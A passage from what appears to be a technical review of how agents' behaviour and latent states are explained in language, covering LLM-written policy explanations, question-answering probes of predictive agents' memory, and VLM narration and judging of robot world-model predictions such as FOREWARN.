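Large language models have made think-aloud recordings unnecessary, because they can write a plausible reason for a move without examples of people explaining their moves. Most of the 2025 and 2026 systems described here still use only the agent's behaviour, meaning the states it encountered and the actions it took.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into written descriptions and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize the agent's strategy from them. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the summaries to highlight videos. Participants who read the summaries and those who watched the highlights did not differ significantly in how well they picked out the summarized agent from three videos, but the readers were significantly more confident on one of the three questions. One participant believed the text had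 revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", but the language model had no access to any code.

A language model may also explain an agent's actions with a strategy the agent isn't following. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested this in a simulated rescue mission with hand-written agents, so the true strategies were known. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments when both strategies would produce the same move, but the moves after it would differ. Given a log of an exploring agent's states and actions, GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of 20 such cases, because it assumed that the agent was there to rescue people.

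The remedy was to fit a decision tree, a readable series of yes/no tests, to the agent's behaviour and give GPT-4 the branch that led to the move. GPT-4 then identified the strategy in 90% of those cases, but named the specific goal in only 35%. The tree only approximates the agent's policy from its behaviour, so this method doesn't read the agent's internal states either.

In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with those based on raw logs, and 4 times higher than with no explanation. Judging by these ratios, participants predicted worse with log-based explanations than with none, though the paper doesn't test this directly. Participants showed no significant preference between tree-based and log-based explanations, and they couldn't reliably detect invented details. In interviews,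 some said that a log-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but that they liked it at least as much as the tree-based one.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained an explainer by rewarding explanations that make an agent's true decision easier to infer. The explainer receives the events leading up to the decision but not the decision itself. This reward discourages empty text, but a false reason would earn full reward if it led readers to infer the right action.

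Other researchers have checked whether such text at least depends on the behaviour it describes:

- Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, asked three language models to explain crashes in the game *Lunar Lander*, then removed the game's name and reversed the way the prompt presented its states. The explanations scored as well or slightly better, which suggests that the models weren't just reciting what they remembered about the game. GPT-5 did the scoring, including of its own explanations.
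- Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert explanations into rules and check how often the rules give the action that the agent took. This catches text that misdescribes behaviour, but not text that names the wrong cause when that cause and the real one always occur together.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The model picks an analysis tool that suits the user's question and puts the result into words. The tool might identify the most important variables, for example, or work out what would have happened after a different action. The explanation therefore depends on what the tool measures, and less on the language model's judgment of what is plausible.

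### Testing understanding instead of satisfaction

Studies of explanations often ask people whether they feel they understand. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that this reveals only people's opinions, and propose tasks such as debugging an agent instead. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores, and that people were satisfied with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no justifying content. The agent in that study taught people about Social Security, so the result may not fully apply to people supervising robots.

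Explanations can also improve satisfaction and understanding together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to identify what had caused an agent's problem, which tested whether they understood it in a way that satisfaction ratings alone could not. In one scenario, 86% of those who received explanations succeeded, compared with 33% of those who didn't. The explanations also left people more satisfied.

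Language models often get the cause wrong when they explain an agent's action. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two models on robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are explicit programs that let the true cause of an action be traced. The models seldom recovered it, even with all the necessary information in the prompt. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked more basic questions about small environments, such as which action is best or whether the goal is still reachable, and computed the exact answers. On deliberately hard cases, three open-weight models scored 85%, 70% and 43%, while random answers scored 51%. A model that fails these questions can't be trusted to explain a decision, but passing shows only that it understands the environment, because the questions don't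 concern any particular agent's reasons.

Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation "only needs to be faithful enough to be useful". People get by with rough ideas of what other people and their pets are thinking. This seems right for predicting an agent in familiar situations, and their participants' predictions support it. It is less convincing for safety, where the situation that matters may never have come up. Suppose one robot stops for people and another stops for orange vests, and everyone they have met so far wore one. Their logs would be identical, so an explainer given only their behaviour would have no basis for describing them differently. A supervisor could tell them apart only by sending in someone without a vest or finding out what each robot's latent state records.

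## Asking questions of a predictive agent's memory

Researchers can find out what a latent state records by training a network to answer questions from it. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale et al., 2020) does this with agents that explored a simulated room. At the end of each episode, a separate network called the decoder had to answer questions such as "what shape is the green object?". The decoder received only the question and the agent's memory, whereas the *Frogger* generator worked from the game board.

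### From the room to the answer

The room was L-shaped and held up to 20 objects, drawn from 50 kinds, such as teddies, bathtubs and scissors, and 10 colours. The simulator rearranged the room for every 30-second episode. The agent saw small images from its own position and never a map. It earned a point the first time it visited each object, and the points became available again once it had visited them all.

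A convolutional network compressed each image, and a recurrent network with two layers of 256 units combined the result with its existing state. The policy chose actions from this state, h, which served as the agent's memory. Das and colleagues trained some agents on reward alone and others with one of two additional predictive objectives. In both, a simulation network started from h and ran forward for up to 16 steps, receiving the agent's actions but no new images.

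- **Contrastive prediction:** a classifier receives the simulation network's output and an encoded image, and has to judge whether the agent really saw that image at that moment.
- **Pixel prediction:** a generative model has to predict the pixels of the future image from the simulation network's output. This objective, SimCore, comes from Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*.

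The simulation network serves only to train the memory. When the agent acts, the policy doesn't consult its predictions.

The decoder is also a recurrent network, and it starts from the agent's memory. It runs for 12 steps, receiving the question at each step, and then assigns a probability to every possible one-word answer. The simulator supplies the correct answer for training.

### Why the gradient stops at the memory

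A network learns by following gradients, which indicate how a small change in each of its parameters would affect the loss. The decoder's loss depends on the memory, so its gradient would normally flow back into the agent and change what the agent stores. Das and colleagues blocked this. With φ for the decoder's parameters, θ for the agent's, u for the question and y for the correct answer, the loss is

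L = −log p_φ(y | u, sg(h_θ)).

The function sg, for "stop gradient", returns h unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so training on questions changes φ but not θ.

Without the block, the agent would learn to store whatever the questions asked about, and the experiment would no longer show what it had picked up from exploring and predicting. Das and colleagues also trained an agent without the block, as a guide to how hard the questions were. (Some world models let a language loss shape the latent state on purpose.)

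### Nine kinds of question

The question-only baseline is an agent that receives only blank images. It is the no-latent control because its decoder can learn which answers are common but nothing about the particular room. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and nearly every figure has a spread of 2–4 points.

| Question | Question only | Reward alone | Contrastive | Pixel | Gradient not stopped |
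|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| As many red objects as blue ones? | 49 | 53 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| As many tables as chairs? | 70 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
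| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Overall | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

Only the memory trained on pixel prediction helped the decoder much. With the other two, the decoder scored about the same overall as the question-only baseline, even though those agents also explored well and had visited every object more than once.

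The overall figures hide large differences in how much the memory contributed. On whether there are as many tables as chairs, the pixel-predicting agent scored 73%, only slightly above the 70% scored by a baseline given the question alone. On the colour of the chair near the table, the agent scored 59% and the baseline 9%. The paper states that every agent beat this baseline, but in its own figures the agent trained on reward alone scored 54% on whether an object is present, below the baseline's 63%.

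That agent did beat the baseline at counting blue objects, by 38% to 24%. One possible reason, which Das and colleagues didn't test, is that the agent's input included its most recent reward. Its memory could then reflect how many objects it had visited without recording what any of them looked like.

They tested whether the decoder had merely memorized which shapes go with which colours by withholding some combinations from its training questions. For example, the training questions might cover blue cars and green tables but never a blue table. At test time, the decoder was asked "what shape is the blue object?" when the correct answer was "table". A decoder relying on memorized pairs would avoid that answer. With the pixel-predicting agent's memory, accuracy was somewhat lower on the withheld combinations than on the training ones, but well above chance. The researchers take this as circumstantial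 evidence that the memory itself represents colour and shape separately. It is better evidence that the decoder can combine colour and shape correctly.

The agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, with 20 kinds of object and the same training settings.

### What the decoder works out for itself

Suppose the memory records every object and its position. A capable decoder could count the tables and the chairs and report that the numbers are equal. The answer would be correct and the memory would support it, but the agent might never have compared the two numbers. A supervisor who took the answer to mean that the agent had noticed the equality would be crediting the agent with a comparison the decoder made.

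In the extreme case, the memory would be a plain recording of the camera images and the decoder a complete vision system. Information theory shows why high accuracy alone can't exclude this. The agent computes h from its inputs x₁, …, x_t (images, past actions and rewards), and no computation can add information about the room, so

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x₁, …, x_t),

where I is mutual information. An unlimited decoder would therefore do at least as well with the raw inputs as with the memory. What makes a memory interesting is that a limited decoder can read the answer from it easily.

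Das and colleagues varied the decoder's capacity by changing how many steps it ran. With the pixel-predicting agent, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell. With the agent trained on reward alone, no number of steps raised accuracy above chance. The researchers conclude that this agent's memory lacked the information.

The contrastive agent calls for caution about that conclusion. Answers decoded from its memory were hardly better than those from the question alone, but a different decoder, which drew a top-down map of the room, did better with this memory than with the one trained on reward alone. The contrastive agent's memory therefore contained some additional information about the room.

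Researchers who study language models have tried to measure how much the decoder itself contributes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give the decoder a second task with randomly assigned answers, which it can only memorize. They define the decoder's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A decoder that does well on both may be succeeding because of its own capacity to learn. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such a task fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialized model, so performance on the random task depends on the vectors as well as the decoder.

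*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct comparison. Its agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. For each square, a linear probe used the agent's memory to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. The probe had only 160 parameters, so it could do little computation itself. Probes that received the raw puzzle board instead of the agent's memory did far worse, which suggests that the agent had already planned the push. Das and colleagues' question-only baseline can't show this, because it tests whether the decoder could guess the answer from the question, not whether the decoder works out the answer itself from information in the memory.

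### Recorded but not necessarily used

Das and colleagues' results show that this decoder could extract facts about the room from the pixel-predicting agent's memory, but not that the agent used those facts to choose its actions.

There is some reason to doubt that it did. The task was to visit objects regardless of their colour or shape, and the agent trained on reward alone did this well even though no decoder could recover either property from its memory. The other agent probably stored colours because it had to predict pixels. The colour of a chair may have mattered as little to that agent's movements as the colour of the wall in the two-door example.

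Das and colleagues didn't test whether editing the memory would change how the agent moved. Bush and colleagues ran this kind of test in Sokoban, and could make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing the representation that their probes had read.

Such edits don't always work. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a stream of symbols towards a required pattern, such as a string ending in 101. The agents chose about half the symbols, and the rest were random. Because the task followed known rules, Allchin could compute its exact state at every step, probe for it and edit it.

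On the 101 task, a probe could read the state well, but the agents still played poorly. Allchin trained five agents from different random starts and shifted each one's memory towards another state. Depending on the agent, this produced a switch to the action appropriate to that state in 4–47% of cases. Shifts of the same size in a random direction produced that action in 4–7% of cases. Two of the five agents responded no more to the shift towards another state than to the random one, so this test gives no evidence that they used the state a probe could read.

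In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss that put the state into the memory, the edits worked in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random directions. A gradient that reaches the agent may therefore change what the agent uses as well as what it stores. This is another reason to block the gradient when the aim is to examine an agent as it is.

### Answers from the simulator

Getting answers from the simulator has advantages over asking people. The simulator stores the position and colour of every object and can easily generate thousands of question-answer pairs. A person watching the agent's video would make mistakes and would tend to describe whatever seemed worth mentioning, so a decoder trained on people's descriptions would also learn what people tend to notice.

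However, the simulator can only answer questions about variables its programmers defined. It stores the colour of a cushion but not whether the cushion looks about to slide off the bed. Even for "near", someone must decide how close two objects have to be.

A simulator also contains information about things the agent has never seen, and training the decoder on answers about them can teach it to produce glosses like "the ball behind the left door" when the agent has never looked there. Das and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their agents visited every object. A person who annotates only the agent's video can't see what is behind the door, but may still guess.

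No matter who supplies these answers, they describe the room rather than the agent's belief about it, so the decoder is marked wrong when it accurately reports a mistaken memory. The decoder got 28% of shape questions wrong with the pixel-predicting agent's memory, and some of those errors may be of this kind. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from cases where the decoder misread the memory.

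Outside a simulator, nobody has the full state to draw answers from, so some researchers instead train decoders on descriptions of outcomes written by a vision-language model.

### Reading frozen video models

Recent work applies the same design to much larger systems. Researchers freeze a trained image or video model, which blocks the gradient as sg does, and train a language model to answer questions from the frozen model's vectors. Most of these frozen models aren't agents, so the experiments test whether a translator can read a latent state, but not whether an agent relies on that state.

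An agent doesn't need to predict pixels to have a readable memory, although in 2020 only the agent that did so had one. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained an encoder to predict features of hidden parts of videos, and connected it to a language model that answers questions about video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, the system could also plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects.

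A language model brings more of its own knowledge than Das and colleagues' decoder, which had learned only from questions about simulated rooms. As a result, the language model may produce fluent, accurate descriptions even when the encoder contributes little, which Liu (2026) calls the attribution problem in *Probing the Latent World*. To avoid this, Liu sorts V-JEPA 2's vectors into eight symbols instead of using language. The symbols differed significantly between types of action but carried at most 0.117 of a possible 3 bits of information about the type of action, and no one yet knows what any symbol means.

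Another remedy is to keep the language model and swap its input. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about a picture from a single vector. It did better with the right vector than with a blank one, another picture's or none. The best score was 33.21 out of 100 when the encoder that made the vector received only the picture, and 65.56 when it also received the question. An agent's memory is like the vector made without the question, because the agent has to store what it sees without knowing what it will be asked.

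A second source of information can also make a translator look better than it is. In *Can World Models Benefit VLMs for World Dynamics?*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on vectors from a frozen video generator. Given a picture of a Mars lander and a rover, the model described the layout correctly but called both objects "rockets". The paper's best system adds vectors from an image encoder trained on captions. These help it name objects, so a correct name is poor evidence that the video generator's vectors identified the object.

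The choice of training questions can matter as much as the latent state. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) trained a language model on a frozen V-JEPA encoder using ordinary captions and questions. The model was then shown two copies of the same clip and asked which played faster, or whether their speeds were equal. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors answered 86.7% of these questions correctly, while the language model answered 33.7%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Most captions can be matched, and most questions answered, from a single frame, so training had never required the model to learn to read speed.

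The researchers then added questions whose answers depend on a change they had made to the video, such as speeding it up or playing it backwards. Because the edit determines the answer, nobody had to annotate the speed. These questions made up about 6% of the training examples. The language model's score on the speed questions rose to 92.8%, although the encoder's vectors had not changed. The same questions left the score at 34.8% at that stage of training when the vectors came from an image encoder that processes each frame separately, so the improvement depended on what V-JEPA's vectors contained.

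A supervisor who had tested only the earlier language model might have concluded that the encoder didn't register speed. A supervisor could make the same mistake about a robot whose latent state records that a shelf is about to give way, if the decoder's training included no questions about shelves.

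## Narrating a robot's imagined futures, from video frames and from latent states

Wu and colleagues had a VLM write a sentence about each future that a robot's world model predicted. This is more open-ended than using a question-answering decoder, which can only reveal what someone thought to ask about. While building their system, FOREWARN, they tried two ways of turning the predictions into words on the same robot. In one, a decoder converted the predicted latent states into images, which an off-the-shelf VLM captioned. In the other, they fed the latent states directly into a VLM they had fine-tuned on hand-written narrations.

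The direct route was right more than twice as often, but only one of the two VLMs was trained on data from this robot, so the comparison doesn't show which route is better.

### From 100 plans to one

The robot was an arm with a camera on its wrist and another facing it. Its tasks were to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps, and put a fork in a bowl. Each task could be done in several ways. For example, the robot could take the cup by the handle, or by the rim with part of the gripper inside, which is unsuitable when serving a guest a drink. Its policy had learned both methods by imitating 100 demonstrations, but it didn't reliably choose the suitable one, and it sometimes knocked the cup over.

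FOREWARN leaves the policy as it is and chooses among its proposals:

1. The policy samples 100 action plans for the current camera images.
2. A clustering step sorts the plans into six groups, called modes, and averages each group into one candidate plan.
3. A DreamerV3 world model encodes the current images and predicts 64 future latent states for each candidate. The system keeps every fourth one.
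4. A single linear layer converts each of these 16 latent states into an input vector for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, in the place where image features would normally go. The VLM writes a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same VLM receives the six sentences and the task description, and picks a plan for the robot to carry out.

In symbols, with zᵢ,ₖ for the k-th latent state kept for plan i,

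ℓᵢ = T(A(zᵢ,₁), …, A(zᵢ,₁₆)) and chosen plan = V(ℓ₁, …, ℓ₆; task),

where A is the linear layer, T is the VLM as narrator and V is the same VLM as judge. The judge works from the sentences, so a detail that the narrator omits can't affect the choice.

To train the narrator, Wu and colleagues collected 350 recordings per task, including failures, and set 50 aside for testing. They wrote a narration of what the robot did in each recording. The world model predicted the later latent states from only the first images and the actions. The VLM then learned to produce the written narration from those predictions. Fine-tuning changed about 0.27% of the VLM's weights and left the world model frozen.

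The whole procedure takes 3.7 seconds, of which the world model needs 0.1, the narrations 1.3 and the final choice 2.3.

### Where each route went wrong

Wu and colleagues judged for themselves whether each narration matched what really happened. The table gives the proportion that did.

| What the VLM received | VLM | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.87 | 0.75 |
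| Latent states encoded from the real future images | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Frames decoded from the predicted latent states | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Real future frames | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Current image, with the planned actions as text | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Most of the frame route's errors came from the captioner. Even with real frames and no world model involved, GPT-4o got 39% of the cup narrations and 57% of the bag narrations wrong. In one example, it described the gripper as holding the edge of the bag when it was holding the middle. Replacing the real frames with decoded ones raised the error rate by another 25 percentage points on the cup and 10 on the bag. This increase reflects the combined effect of predicting the wrong future and decoding it poorly into images.

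The latent route gives a rough idea of how much of that loss came from prediction and how much from decoding the latent states into images. On that route, replacing the real future with the predicted one lowered the score by only 5 points on the cup and 2 on the bag, so most of the 25 points lost on the cup presumably came from decoding. The world model worked with images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are too coarse to show clearly where a finger touches a cup handle. However, the fine-tuned VLM was trained on predicted latent states and may have learned to compensate for their errors, while GPT-4o had no such training. A cleaner test would encode the real future images, decode them again and caption the result. Any drop in score compared with the original images would then come from the decoder alone.

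The gap between the two routes is even less reliable evidence of whether latent states are better than frames. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model from 2024, prompted to watch the grasp and not to hallucinate the contact position, while the Llama model had been fine-tuned on hundreds of narrations of this robot handling this cup. Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence for fine-tuning. A fair comparison of the inputs would require fine-tuning a VLM on decoded frames with the same narrations.

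The cup narrations also fell into only three kinds: a grasp by the handle, a grasp by the rim, and a failed grasp. A narration could therefore convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the outcome. If the three kinds were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time, close to GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.36 on decoded frames. If errors were also spread evenly over the wrong answers, an accuracy of 0.87 would correspond to 0.90 bits, 0.61 to 0.23 bits, and 0.36 to almost nothing.

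Automatic scoring would have missed some of this. A sentence about the handle differs by a word or two from one about the rim, and measures of word overlap couldn't cleanly separate such a pair from two descriptions of the same grasp. A language model was a better scorer, but it still gave the captions of decoded frames 0.56 out of 1 on the cup and 0.60 on the bag.

The VLM in the last row of the table is close to a no-latent control. It was trained on the same narrations and received the current image and the plan, but no latent states. Its low scores show that training on the narrations alone was not enough for it to guess well, so the latent states did contribute something. How much is less clear, because the training settings also differed, including a learning rate ten times lower, and the plan was given as a long list of numbers in text, a format VLMs read poorly. The world model had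 received the same plan, and the gripper goes to a different place for the handle than for the rim, so a small network given only the planned gripper positions might have told the two grasps apart. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the latent states added a prediction about the cup or only put the plan into a form the VLM could read.

### Correct narrations of incorrect predictions

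Suppose the world model predicts that the cup will stay in the gripper, but in the recording it slips. The annotator, who watched the recording, writes that the grasp failed. Fine-tuning then teaches the VLM to write "failed" in response to latent states that represent a success. If slips tend to follow a certain approach angle, the VLM can learn to report a failure when it recognises that angle, even if the world model predicted a success. This makes its narrations more accurate about what actually happens but less faithful to the world model's predictions.

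There is slight evidence that this happened. An error breakdown covers 20 rollouts per task. On the cup task, the world model's prediction was right 80% of the time and the narration 90%. If Wu and colleagues judged both against the real outcome, the narration was right in at least two rollouts where the prediction was wrong. The figures for the bag, 75% and 70%, don't imply any such rollouts. Two rollouts are very few, but the training method gives a reason to expect more cases like them.

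Such corrections help when steering the robot, but they hide the world model's mistakes from a supervisor who wants to find them. Annotators could describe the decoded rollout instead of the recording, which would reward the VLM for reporting the prediction, mistakes included. But the VLM would then also learn to repeat any errors the decoder introduced.

### Choosing a plan by its description

Wu and colleagues next let the system control the robot, first with the task descriptions used in training and then with reworded ones that called for a different method. The original cup task was to serve water to a guest. In the reworded version, the handle was covered with oil, so the robot should grasp the cup by the rim. The table gives success rates.

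| How the system chose a plan | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, reworded | Bag, reworded | Fork, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| VLM judging narrations of latent states | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| VLM choosing from latent states without narrating | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Classifier on the same latent states | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
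| VLM judging narrations made without a world model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The paper reports 20 trials for each figure, but its margins of error are consistent with 10, as is the fact that every rate is a multiple of one tenth. With either number of trials, a difference of 0.10 or 0.20 on a single task could easily be chance. The difference on reworded tasks is much larger, with 70% for narrations and 10% for the classifier across the three tasks combined.

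The classifier was a small network trained to label each predicted future a success or a failure, with all its training labels based on the first task description. It did exactly as well as the narrations on the original tasks, but it kept choosing the handle when the handle became the wrong choice. In a separate test of advance warnings, its yes/no predictions on the reworded cup task were right only 10% of the time, so reversing every prediction would have made it right 90% of the time. The latent states evidently gave it enough information to identify the outcome, but it still labeled outcomes according to the first task description.

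Text therefore helps because someone can judge it by a new standard without retraining the translator. A classifier that sorted outcomes into "handle", "rim" and "failed" and passed the label to a VLM would probably have done about as well on the cup. Free-form sentences should help more when nobody can list the outcomes beforehand, but these tasks didn't test that. The VLM that skipped the narration is the better comparison, since it could read the new task description. It still fell to between 0.30 and 0.40, apparently because it had learned to pick plans that suited the old description.

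FOREWARN relies on its narrations by design when its judge chooses among plans, so swapping the narrations of two plans would be expected to swap how the judge treats them. This holds even if a narration is unfaithful to its latent states, because a false narration can still cause a choice. The base policy proposes its plans without reading any text, so "It grasps the cup by the handle" can explain why the system picked that plan out of six, but not why the policy proposed it.

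### Captions that include "none of the above"

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which shares two authors with FOREWARN, returned to captioning decoded frames. It used Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning, to write the captions. The robot put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes.

The prompt for the VLM captioner contained example images with the correct answers, and rules for reading the picture. For instance, the grasp had succeeded if the wrist camera showed only part of the cup's edge, and failed if it showed the complete round outline. The VLM applied these rules to the final frame and wrote one sentence, so it could miss earlier events, such as the gripper brushing against another object.

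The policy in this system planned only a few actions ahead, so the researchers alternated it with the world model. The policy proposed actions, the world model predicted the resulting images, and the policy responded to the last image. A badly drawn image could therefore change the plan as well as its caption.

A second VLM then chose among the captions of ten sampled plans, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Yuan and colleagues were mainly concerned about overconfidence. An instruction to put the cup "in a bin" doesn't specify which bin, but a VLM will often pick one anyway. They corrected for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options large enough to contain the right ones with a chosen frequency, here 85%:

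- **Calibration:** for each of 80 scenarios with known answers, find the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any correct option at any stage, and subtract it from 1. Sort the 80 results and call the 69th smallest q. (The rank is 0.85 × 81 = 68.85, rounded up.)
- **Use:** keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.6 and the VLM gives "left bin" 0.5 and "right bin" 0.45, both stay in the set.

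The robot acts if the set contains a single plan. If more than one option remains, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it what to do.

The method works best if the probabilities are sensible to begin with. The researchers therefore had the VLM list what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning was, then judge the options under each meaning separately. With y for an option, ℓ for the captions and θ for a possible meaning, the combined probability is

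P(y | ℓ, instruction) = Σ P(y | ℓ, θ) P(θ | instruction),

where the sum runs over the possible meanings.

On the cup task, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, whether the instruction was clear or ambiguous. Letting a VLM choose among the captions without calibration raised this to 80% for clear instructions and 50% for ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions to the user raised the rates to 85% and 65%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the increase from 80% to 85% is one trial. The uncalibrated version is labeled FOREWARN in the paper, but the experiment compares ways of choosing among captions and does not test frames against latent states.

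The 85% guarantee covers only the choice among captions. Yuan and colleagues state that they assumed the predicted futures always match reality and the captions are correct and complete. If all the captions were right in only 90% of scenarios, the guarantee would drop to 75%, because wrong captions and wrong choices could occur in different scenarios. A false caption can also remove the doubt that would have prompted a question, because the VLM may be rightly confident that the caption fits the instruction even though it misdescribes the predicted future.

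*Do What You Say* (2025) applies a similar check to a robot whose policy writes its own sub-plan in words. GPT-4o compares the first image and the final images of each candidate action sequence with that sub-plan, and a sequence passes if its outcome matches. This tests whether the robot would follow its own sub-plan, while the other two systems compare the robot's imagined future with the user's request.

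### Judging policies by their imagined videos

VLMs also watch imagined videos in order to compare policies, which saves running every policy on a real robot. Each policy acts inside a world model, and a VLM scores the resulting videos. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the aim as agreement between two success rates for each policy π, one measured on real robots and one in the world model:

ρ = Corr(S_real(π), S_wm(π)).

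Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, achieved a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, using GPT-4o to score 4,186 imagined videos. GPT-4o had done little better than guess when it captioned FOREWARN's decoded frames, so this may seem surprising. But a judge that is often wrong can still rank policies correctly. If it gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of videos, whatever the policy, then a policy with a true success rate of p will score

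e + (1 − 2e)p.

With e = 0.3, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 38%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 62%. The scores rank the policies correctly, and their correlation with the true success rates would be perfect apart from sampling noise, which is small with about 500 videos per policy. But a supervisor who reads one caption before one movement can't average out the errors, and would be misled 30% of the time.

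Agreement on single clips can be much weaker. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) also decodes predicted latent states into images, but a model then scores the images for progress on the task instead of captioning them. The model's scores for imagined clips correlated at 0.66 with its scores for the real ones. The system still raised a robot's success with unfamiliar objects from 23.75% to 66.25%, although part of the gain came from simple movements that the researchers added to the policy's proposals. With only the policy's own proposals, success was 42.5%. A score gives a supervisor less information than a sentence, since it doesn't describe what the robot is expected to do wrong.

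A judge that answers yes or no will also record a policy failure when the video itself is faulty, for example when an object vanishes halfway through. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that score robot behaviour, points out that judging a generated video means deciding both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video accurately shows what would have happened. Jeon and colleagues tried to separate these two judgments with a scale from 0 to 5 that gives partial credit for progress made before the fault appeared.

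They also had the judge assess success from two fixed cameras and use the wrist camera only to spot faults in the video. When it could use the wrist camera to assess success too, the rank correlation with real results fell from 0.970 to 0.862. The wrist view changes quickly, and the world model makes most of its visible errors there. These errors are a problem for captions of grasping, because the wrist camera is the one that shows which part of the cup the gripper is holding. FOREWARN's captioner received wrist images, and the rules that Yuan and colleagues wrote for judging a grasp depend on them.

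Other evaluations handle faulty video in ways that could hide real problems:

- *WorldArena* (2026) has a VLM compare the last frames of a generated video with a recording of the task done correctly, and tells it to allow for visual hallucinations such as deformed objects. In FOREWARN's bag task, a deformed object could be a correct prediction that the crisps will be crushed.
- *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five VLM verdicts on each video. If each verdict were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. But all five verdicts concern the same frames, and a convincing picture of a grasp that wouldn't have held could mislead every one of them.

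*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how often such pictures occur. The researchers ran 240 action sequences from four policies through several world models and had people judge the videos, so that a VLM's mistakes would not affect the result. The baseline world models tended to show completed tasks when the grasp had failed. A line fitted to their results gives an apparent success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds. After further training to make the video follow the robot's actions, the average error in the success rate fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

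A high correlation may also not hold for new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model.

### Whether better captioners have closed the gap

None of these later experiments repeats FOREWARN's comparison using a newer captioner, so the evidence is indirect. Yuan and colleagues' results show that captions of decoded frames can now steer a robot well, given example images and written rules. However, their outcomes were also easier to tell apart, because moving a cup from the left bin to the right changes much of the picture, while a grasp by the rim may differ from a grasp by the handle in only a few pixels. A more recent VLM is also not always a better judge. In Jeon and colleagues' evaluation, scores from Gemini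 2.5 Flash correlated with real results at 0.944, below GPT-4o's 0.989.

VLMs have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a current one could probably caption the real frames of the cup and bag far more accurately. That would remove the largest source of error in the frame-based approach but not the decoder's errors, because a caption can't contain more information about a latent state than the picture it describes. A translator that reads the latent state directly avoids this limit, but unlike an off-the-shelf captioner, it needs training examples. For a robot whose decoder produces clear images, captioning frames may well take less work.

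### What the frames omit and what they invent

A decoder trained to reproduce pixels may draw small things badly because they barely affect the training loss. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels is about 0.2% of a 64-by-64 image, but it may show whether the finger is inside the cup.

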